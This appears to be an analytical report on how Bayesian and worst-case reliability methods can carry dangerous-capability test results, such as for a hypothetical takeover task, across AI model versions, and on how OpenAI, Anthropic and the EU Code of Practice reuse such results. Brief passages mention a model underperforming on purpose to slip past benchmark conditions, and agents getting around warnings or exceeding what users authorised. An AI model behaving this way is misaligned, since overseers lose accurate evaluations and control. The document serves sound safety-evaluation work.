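Suppose a developer starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, and version 1 then fails all 200 attempts at the takeover. If the developer gives this record full weight, it can be 87% confident that version 2 succeeds less than 1% of the time. If it counts each old attempt as a quarter of an attempt, its confidence is 40%. If it ignores the old record, its confidence is 1%.

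This method is called a power prior. *Generalized Power Priors for Improved Bayesian Inference with Historical Data* (2025) credits it to Ibrahim and Chen (2000) and defines it as

prior for version 2 ∝ (likelihood of the old results)^w × initial prior,

where w is a weight from 0 to 1. For a success rate θ, 200 failures have likelihood (1 − θ)^200. A weight of one quarter turns this into (1 − θ)^50, the likelihood of 50 failures.

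| Weight on the old record | Confidence that version 2's rate is below 1% | Straight failures by version 2 needed for 95% confidence | Estimated rate if version 2 instead succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 98 | 1.9% |
| 1/4 | 40% | 248 | 6.5% |
| 0 | 1% | 298 | 33% |

The last column shows the danger of fixing the weight in advance. Three successes in ten should make the developer doubt that version 1's record is relevant, but a developer that had already fixed the weight at full would still estimate a success rate of only 1.9%.

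The normalized power prior, one of several methods compared in *From priors to performance* (2026), treats the weight on the old record as another unknown. If the developer considers the three weights in the table equally plausible, three successes in ten attempts raise the probability of zero weight to 97%, and the estimated success rate is 32%. Ten straight failures by version 2 would be harder to interpret. They would raise the developer's confidence that the success rate is below 1% from 43% to 65%, mostly by shifting weight onto the old record, but a version that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row.

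According to *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026), how much to borrow from old data has been an open question since the power prior was introduced. The paper derives the weight that is best by one measure of predictive accuracy, and finds that fully compatible old data should get full weight. But a developer that has just retrained a model doesn't know how compatible the two versions are. The right weight can also differ between old negative results and old positive ones, as the earlier retraining example showed.

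### Treating versions as one population

A developer with several old versions can treat them and the new one as draws from a common population. Suppose the developer thinks the share of versions with the capability is equally likely to be 5% or 50%. The new version then has a 27.5% chance of having it. If thorough testing shows that four earlier versions all lack the capability, the 5% share becomes much more likely, and the new version's chance drops to 8.2%.

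If one of the four earlier versions had the capability, the new version's chance of having it would be 32%, whether that earlier version was the oldest or the newest. The method assumes that the versions are exchangeable, which is a poor assumption when each is meant to be better than the last. The developer could add a trend but would have to estimate it from a few versions.

Engineers have used models of this kind for nuclear plants. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes two drawbacks to these models: the assessor must give a probability to every possible population, and must show that the old systems are similar enough to the new one, which is often hard with software.

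Population models work better when there is plenty of data. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a population model to 29,923 results from 54 AI models on nine benchmarks, so that estimates for model and benchmark pairs with few results can draw on the rest of the data. The population model includes separate terms for how well an AI model suits a benchmark and how well it works with a particular scaffold on that benchmark, since both can change the rankings even when the AI models' average abilities stay the same.

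Borrowing also pulls estimates for unusual versions towards the average. If the old versions' rates average 1% and their record counts for about as much as 100 attempts, three successes in ten attempts by version 2 would give it an estimated rate of only 3.6%. A *robust* meta-analytic prior, also covered in *From priors to performance*, guards against this by mixing the population's distribution with a vague one. If the developer puts 20% of its prior on a distribution in which all rates are equally likely, the estimate rises to 33%.

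### The worst case for a replacement

Littlewood and colleagues apply conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method described earlier, to a new safety system that replaces an old one. The unknown is each system's failure rate, meaning its chance of failing when something calls on it. The assessor makes two statements:

- With confidence c, the new system is no worse than the old one.
- With confidence 1 − α, the old system's failure rate is at most p. The doubt about this bound is α.

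The two statements are both true with probability at least c − α, because the old system exceeds its bound with probability at most α. If both are true, the new system's failure rate is at most p. If either is false, the new system might fail every time, which is a rate of 1. Its expected failure rate is therefore at most

(c − α) × p + (1 − c + α) × 1 = 1 − (c − α)(1 − p).

With p = 0.001, α = 0.01 and c = 0.9, the bound is 0.111, more than a hundred times p. Almost all of it comes from the 11% probability that at least one statement is false. If α is as large as c, the bound is 1, which any probability satisfies.

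Tests on the new system quickly improve the bound. A system that always fails can't pass any test, so the worst case for that 11% becomes a failure rate low enough that the system could plausibly have passed every test, but high enough to raise the expected failure rate. After 10 passes that worst-case rate is about 0.096, and after 1,000 it is about 0.002. The table shows the worst-case expected failure rate, with p and α as before.

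| Tests passed, with no failures | c = 0.9 | c = 0.99 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11089 | 0.02098 | 0.01099 |
| 10 | 0.00513 | 0.00171 | 0.00135 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.00100 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |

No number of passed tests can bring the bound below p. The assessor's stated beliefs allow the old system's failure rate to be exactly p and the new system to be exactly as good as the old one. The worst-case prior therefore gives zero probability to any rate below p, and test results can't raise a probability of zero. Littlewood and colleagues call this "an unhelpfully bullish way to be cautious".

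To get below p, the assessor has to say how much better than p the old system might be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the old system never fails. With c = 0.9, there is then at least a 40% chance that neither system ever fails. The worst-case expected failure rate drops to 0.00036 after 1,000 passes and 0.000037 after 10,000. For an AI developer, the equivalent of an old system that never fails is a version 1 that has no chance of completing the takeover.

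### How an old system's record can be too optimistic

Littlewood and colleagues warn that using the probability distribution for an old system's failure rate as the prior for its replacement can be optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is at least as good. Suppose the old failure rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.001, and the new rate is 0.01 in the first case and still 0.001 in the second.

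| Tests passed by the new system | Expected rate, using the old distribution | Correct expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0505 | 0.0055 |
| 10 | 0.0268 | 0.0053 |
| 30 | 0.0051 | 0.0049 |
| 100 | 0.0010 | 0.0036 |

The old distribution is more cautious for the first 30 passes and too optimistic after that. A hundred clean tests practically rule out a failure rate of 0.1 but not one of 0.01, so the engineers have made the remaining faults harder to detect by improving a bad system.

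The same could happen to a developer that trains a model to remove a capability and only partly succeeds. If the training cuts the success rate from 10% to 1%, a hundred failed attempts are much weaker evidence that the capability is absent than they would have been before the training.

### When "no worse" means "no more capable"

For a dangerous capability, the feared event is a success at the task, so "no worse" means "no more capable". A developer might be able to defend that claim for a smaller variant of version 1. Suppose the developer is 90% confident that this variant, version 2, is no more capable, and is 87% confident, based on the 200 failed attempts, that version 1's success rate is below 1%. Then c is 0.9, α is 0.13 and p is 0.01.

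H2 is still the claim that version 2 succeeds in at least 10% of attempts. The same two statements also limit the probability of H2 if the worst case assigns the remaining 23% probability to a success rate of exactly 10%.

| Straight failures by version 2 | Highest expected success rate | Highest probability of H2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 10% |
| 30 | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 1.1% | Under 0.01% |

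The expected rate can't go below 1%, but the probability of H2 keeps falling because H2's threshold is well above 1%. These figures are based on the assumption that attempts are independent. They would be weaker if we suspected that successes cluster, as Salako and Zhao found for a single system.

If the developer is only 5% confident that version 2 is no more capable than version 1, c is less than α and the upper limit on version 2's success rate is 100%. Version 1's failures then don't rule out any success rate for version 2, so any reassurance has to come from tests on version 2 or from evidence about how much the training could have added.

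Positive results from an old version are more useful here. Three successes in ten attempts gave 98% confidence that the early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview succeeds more than 10% of the time. By the same reasoning as before, a developer that is 95% confident that a successor is at least as capable can be at least 93% confident that the successor's rate is also above 10%.

The evidence for "no worse" must also measure the property that the safety claim is about. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of an argument that an updated language model is safe because people used its two predecessors safely for over a year and it does at least as well as they did on the same safety benchmarks. If those benchmarks measure refusals, the results are little evidence that the new model is no more capable, because a model can refuse more harmful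 requests than its predecessors and still be better at breaking into networks.

### When more clean results make things worse

Salako and colleagues find that a long clean record on the old system can reduce the confidence an assessor can justify in the new one. To apply their formula to an AI model, suppose the developer has not yet tested version 2. The developer is 90% confident, for each version separately, that the version succeeds in at most 0.1% of attempts, and 95% confident that version 2 is no more capable than version 1.

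| Straight failures by version 1 | Highest probability of H2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 50 | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 14% |
| 5,000 | 90% |

The developer's statements don't rule out that version 2 is more dangerous precisely when version 1 is very safe. For example, they allow a 5% chance that version 1 can never succeed while version 2 succeeds 10% of the time. Thousands of failures by version 1 make it more plausible that its success rate is zero rather than 0.1%, which also makes this combination more plausible.

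In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) remove the paradox with a stronger assumption, which they call unconditional improvement. Under this assumption, the new system's failure rate is very likely to be no higher than the old one's, and that probability is the same whatever the old rate is. In the example, a very long clean record on version 1 then lowers the highest possible probability of H2 to 5%.

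Ten failed attempts by version 2 would lower that to 1.8%, compared with 3.8% if the developer had no record for version 1. After 50 failed attempts, both figures are below 0.1%, so the old record hardly matters. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, likewise find that old evidence helps most when there is little experience with the new system.

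The stronger assumption is reasonable when engineers add an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system, because the new system fails only where the old one would have failed. The closest AI equivalent is probably a filter that can block version 1's actions but can't add any. The assumption is harder to justify for a smaller variant. Smaller models may usually be less capable, but a particular small model could be an exception. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues also note that a change made to improve performance need not improve safety.

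### Are the bounds too pessimistic to use?

A developer that gives full weight to version 1's 200 failures would expect version 2 to succeed about 0.5% of the time. The worst-case figure is 24%, or 14% if the developer is certain that version 2 is no more capable. A bound that far above the ordinary estimate could stop a developer from ever releasing anything.

Littlewood and colleagues accept that their bounds may be too conservative to use directly in some safety arguments. In one of their examples, an assessor has a full probability distribution for the old system and is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. This assessor needs 100,000 failure-free tests to claim a failure rate of 0.000114, while a standard calculation that uses no evidence from the old system requires only 40,394. An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse can claim a rate of 0.0000263 after 100,000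 tests, while the standard calculation would require about 175,000. These comparisons are rough because the paper's figures are expected rates and the standard ones are 99% confidence limits.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the worst-case method to a single system that has failed some of its tests. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into ranges and gives each range a probability. The method then puts all of each range's probability on the single rate that, given the test results, most lowers the chance that the system will handle the next m demands without failing.

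The table compares this method with an ordinary calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely. It shows how many tests, including failures, each method needs for 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will succeed.

| Failures so far | All rates equally likely | Worst case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 | 5.5 |
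| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 | 5.3 |

The worst-case assessor here assigns probabilities only to a few broad ranges of failure rate. They give 0.01% to rates below 1 in 10,000, most of it to rates above 1 in a million, and the other 99.99% to rates above 1 in 10,000. The ordinary calculation uses the same probabilities but also assumes that the 99.99% is spread evenly across its range, which explains why the two answers differ. As the assessor adds more and narrower ranges, the worst case approaches the ordinary answer.

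With only two ranges, a single failure reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, however many tests the system passes. The stated beliefs allow all the probability in the lower range to be at a failure rate of zero, which the failure rules out, and all the probability in the upper range to be at rates close to 1. Salako and Muhammad think it is misguided to call this result too conservative, because it shows what the stated beliefs fail to exclude. Their logic is sound, but an assessor who knows that the system passed thousands of tests has good reason to reject a failure rate near 1. The right response to such a bound is to look for a defensible belief that the assessor has not yet stated.

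Suppose version 1 completes the takeover once, and the developer retrains it and restarts the count from zero. If the developer starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, it would need 4,602 straight failures to be 99% confident that the next 46 attempts will fail. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more conservative to keep the whole record and assume that the repair changed nothing, which would take 9,229 attempts in total. Keeping the whole record is cautious only if the retraining can't have made the model more capable.

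Littlewood and colleagues suggest using the worst case to check more optimistic methods. The developer can work out how confident it would have to be in version 1's bound, and in the claim that version 2 is no more capable, for the worst case to match its preferred estimate. With 200 failures from version 1 and no tests on version 2, the worst-case bound is 14% even if the developer is certain that version 2 is no more capable. An estimate of 0.5% therefore depends on assumptions about version 1 that the developer has yet to defend.

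## How developers and regulators use results from earlier versions

AI developers usually rely on written judgement, not a calculated bound, to decide whether an old result still applies. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared the safety testing of eight developers. For biological and chemical risks, it noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai ran their final evaluations on the version they released. It didn't say this about Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Those four may also have tested the version they released, but outsiders can't assume that they did.

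Even "the version they released" can be ambiguous. The comparison lists OpenAI's entry only as GPT-5, but GPT-5 is a family of models and settings, and OpenAI did not test all of them separately.

### When one version stands in for another

Developers report their tests in system cards, which they publish when they release a model. The table shows five cases in which OpenAI's cards rely on results from another version.

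| Version released | Version tested | Tests it covers | Reason for relying on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | gpt-5-thinking | Safety evaluations | Same model, with less computing |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | A near-final checkpoint | Two outside groups' tests | The checkpoint was "representative" |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model | Attacks on well-defended software | Terra and Luna do worse on easier tests |
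| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model | The hardest biology tests | Luna does worse on easier tests |
| dots, which are always-on agents | GPT-6 Astra | Biology and hacking tests | Astra powers the agents |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls the results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies" for those of gpt-5-thinking-pro, and says that OpenAI therefore did not rerun the evaluations. The pro setting uses the same weights but does more computing in parallel, so it counts as a new version by the definition used here. This statement covers tests of behaviour such as refusals, jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals) and deception. The same reasoning would be riskier for tests of dangerous capabilities. If a system could run ten independent attempts at once and pick out any that worked, a success rate of 2% would rise to 18%, enough to make H true.

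Developers who call a result a strong proxy are assuming a very small transition probability. In the running example, a negative on test A leaves version 1 with a 5.9% probability of H. If extra computing can add the capability but not remove it, the chance that it does add it must be below 4.4% to keep the new version's probability of H under the 10% release threshold.

OpenAI later narrowed its claim in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which "generally" treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it thinks the Pro setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. In *GPT 5.5*, his review of the card, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is fine in most cases. This rule is better than the one for GPT-5, but OpenAI still has to know in advance where Pro's extra computing will matter.

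The amount of computing used in a test can change which of two models looks more capable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Sol did better when the two used similar numbers of tokens, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached a higher maximum score (30.3%, against 22.1% for GPT-6 Sol) by using far more tokens. A claim that one version is "no more capable" than another therefore has to specify how many tokens each version used.

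### Relying on a ranking

OpenAI's safety plan, the Preparedness Framework, classes dangerous capabilities as High or the more severe Critical. To rule out Critical hacking ability in GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had it spend several days at a time looking for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. Sol found memory flaws and built parts of attacks but never a complete one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) extends this negative result to Terra and Luna because they are smaller and do worse on easier tests, such as a set of hacking puzzles.

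Terra can have the capability only if Sol also has it or Terra is more capable than Sol in this area. If a developer puts the chance of the first at 5% and the second at 3%, it can put the chance that Terra has the capability at no more than 8%. This bound is useful, but the 3% is hard to justify from the puzzles. OpenAI thinks Sol failed mainly because it was poor at judging which leads to pursue and how to turn them into attacks. The puzzles test little of this because they cover only prepared attack paths, as OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

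The GPT-6 Luna case shows how far a ranking of models on easier tests holds on harder ones. OpenAI skipped the Critical biology tests for Luna because the model scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four High tests. The table lists published scores for three of the High tests alongside the Critical results.

| Test | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.5% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
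| High: errors in published protocols | 54% | 43.5% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| High: errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 38.6% |
| Critical: packaging of virus shells | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.534 | Not tested |
| Critical: protein function | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.273 | Not tested |
| Critical: coronavirus cell entry | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.463 | Not tested |
| Critical: phage–plasmid co-evolution (lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.9 | Not tested |

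GPT-6 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on two of these three High tests, but slightly higher on two of the four Critical ones. Chance alone can rank one model below another. If two models were equally able and the tests were independent, a given model would score lower on all four High tests one time in 16.

The better argument for skipping the tests is that GPT-5.6 Sol missed every Critical threshold. It missed three by a wide margin, so Luna, which scored lower than Sol on the tests for the High threshold, would have to do much better than Sol to reach them. Sol missed the threshold on the virus-shell test by much less.

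### New tools and unfinished checkpoints

OpenAI's dots have their own cloud computers, work for long periods and often delegate tasks to other agents. OpenAI gives them the same capability ratings as Astra, Critical for hacking and High for biology. A retest could not raise the hacking rating, since Critical is the top level, but it could matter for biology, where the new tools could in principle take the agents from High to Critical.

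OpenAI reran some behaviour tests with time budgets ranging from four minutes to a simulated year. In one, Astra at its highest reasoning setting had originally tried to get around a warning in 17.4% of runs. With the time budgets, it did so in 15.0% to 17.2% of runs, so the earlier result was a good guide. In a new test, however, the share of runs flagged for moderately exceeding what the user had authorised rose from 8.6% to 19.7% when OpenAI increased the number of tasks between the first and last from five to ten. The weights and tools were the same, so results from short jobs may be a poor guide to behaviour in long ones.

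Outside testers often have to evaluate a model before it is finished. Irregular, a security company, and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, both tested a near-final checkpoint of GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI calls the checkpoint representative, which assumes that the remaining training changed little. Anthropic found differences between snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests that developers should check this assumption, for example by rerunning a few of the tasks on the finished model.

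### How often capabilities come and go

OpenAI's published results allow a rough estimate of transition probabilities. Its cyber range has 15 scenarios in which a model attacks a simulated network, and a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. The counts below come from the GPT-5.4 card.

| Change of version | Passes by the old version | Of these, failed by the new one | Failures by the old version | Of these, passed by the new one |
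|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex | 8 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4 Thinking | 12 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 2 | 10 | 5 |

The new version failed 10% of the scenarios that the old one had passed (losses) and passed 50% of those that the old one had failed (gains). If we treat the scenarios as independent, the 95% intervals are 1% to 32% for losses and 19% to 81% for gains. If we apply the 10% and 50% rates to the running example, version 2 would have a 52% probability of H after a negative result on version 1, instead of the earlier 19.7%.

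These rates are crude. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 19% chance of failing all 16, so some apparent gains and losses are probably luck. The second change is also between a coding model and a general-purpose one. Still, a developer that wants to assume a gain of less than 5% should explain why its change is so much smaller than these.

Large gains can also come quickly. On Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 hacking targets, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on one target, and GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, succeeded on ten. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, from the same generation as Astra, each succeeded on one.

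### When the tests change too

Old results can lose value when the developer finds a fault in the test. In March 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.4 Thinking fell below the High level for AI self-improvement. Part of the evidence was a set of 20 problems that had delayed OpenAI's own research, on which its best model scored 8.33%. In July, OpenAI replaced the set after finding that some problems could not be solved under the test conditions. If half of the 20 were unsolvable, the best model would have solved about 17% of the solvable ones. OpenAI had other evidence for its March conclusion, but this part was weaker than it had appeared.

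OpenAI also replaced its old hacking puzzles with 63 that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved. Choosing puzzles this way can exaggerate later progress, because some of the old model's failures were bad luck. For example, a model that solves each of 200 puzzles half the time would, with two attempts at each, fail about 50 of them twice. If a developer keeps only those puzzles, the model's recorded score on the new set is zero, but it would solve about half of them if it tried again. A fair comparison needs fresh attempts by the old model on the new set.

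A new system card's scores for an earlier model may also describe a different version from the one the developer first released. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of earlier models and may differ from those published at launch.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's safety plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes comparing new models with earlier ones. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026. This version puts less weight on whether a model crosses a capability threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports covering all its models, as well as a system card for each new one. If a new model is "significantly more capable", Anthropic must discuss how it affects the previous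 Risk Report.

In Bayesian terms, the last Risk Report supplies the prior, and the discussion should give an estimate of what the new model changes. Putting less weight on thresholds helps because a yes-or-no verdict does not record how close the old model came to the threshold. However, it may also make it harder for outsiders to tell which results would have changed the conclusion.

A duty that applies only to significant changes could also miss a series of small ones. If each of ten updates has a 3% chance of adding a capability, the probability that the model has it rises from 5.9% to 31%. Regular Risk Reports limit this problem if Anthropic reassesses its models thoroughly each time.

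Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic evaluated under the new policy. Anthropic tested it directly and compared it with earlier models on many of the same tasks. In a virology trial, people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors in their protocols, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, so even a developer whose models are steadily improving can't assume that every score will rise.

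Mythos Preview beat the best human performance on every automated AI research task, so passing these tests no longer shows how far above the human level a model is. Anthropic therefore relied heavily on judgement when it concluded that Mythos Preview could not yet replace its researchers, and it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### The European rule

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code published in July 2025, sets conditions for relying on an earlier model. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

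- It does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause that harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- It knows of no difference in design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk.

The main benefit is that the developer does not have to bring in independent outside evaluators for that risk. Under the Code, the developer also does not have to give a probability that the new model is more dangerous.

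If random noise affected each score, a new model exactly as capable as the reference would score no higher on every one of four independent benchmarks only one time in 16. A margin of error would allow for this noise, but a wide margin would also let through real gains. The benchmarks also have to measure the relevant danger, and a model that underperforms on purpose could meet the condition while being more capable than the reference.

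The third condition covers what benchmarks can miss, such as better tools, but it depends on what the developer knows. The exemption removes outside evaluators, who might notice a difference that the developer overlooked. A regulator could reduce this risk by having outsiders test a random sample of the models that developers declare similarly safe.

### What a retest would add

The case for reusing results is strong when the change is small and the tests take a lot of computing or expert time. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, the equivalent of about 80 years on one chip. Tests with human experts are slow, and repeating them for every minor setting would leave less time to test versions that are more likely to be dangerous. If a new version has better safeguards than the one it replaces, delaying its release also keeps the weaker safeguards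 in use for longer.

Besides checking the latest change, a retest can also catch a capability that an earlier test missed. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 versions that have passed test A, about 59 already have the capability. An update with a 1% chance of adding it and no chance of removing it gives it to about nine more. If the developer then runs test B, and the two tests are conditionally independent, B catches 41 of the 59 and about seven of the nine. Most of the benefit comes from capabilities that A missed the first time. A developer that justifies skipping B only by saying the update is small overlooks this. Rerunning A instead would be less useful, because any blind spot in the suite would remain.

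A developer could reuse most results from a nearly identical version and spend the savings on a new kind of test. This would be a better use of the money than repeating the whole suite, unless the developer had reason to think the change between versions affected what the suite measures.

### Words instead of probabilities

None of these system cards gives a numerical posterior probability that a model has a dangerous capability, and no developer appears to publish one. OpenAI treats GPT-5.4 Thinking as High for hacking because it "cannot rule out" that the model has reached that level. Anthropic calls the remaining risk from known biological and chemical weapons "very low but not negligible". It calls the risk of harm from a misaligned model very low, but higher than for previous models.

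Anthropic came closest to giving a probability when it surveyed 18 of its staff about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on its scaffolding. These are individual opinions about one capability, and Anthropic did not turn them into a probability of its own.

A verbal judgement such as "very low" can support a decision, but other people can't update it without knowing what probability it stands for. If it means 0.1%, a positive result on test A raises the probability to 0.4%, and if it means 5%, the same result raises it to 17%. Developers may reasonably worry that a published figure would look more precise than it is. They could publish a range instead, or start by estimating how often reused results give the wrong rating. A developer can do this by taking each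 pair of successive versions it has fully tested and calculating the share in which the first version's results would have given the wrong rating for the second.
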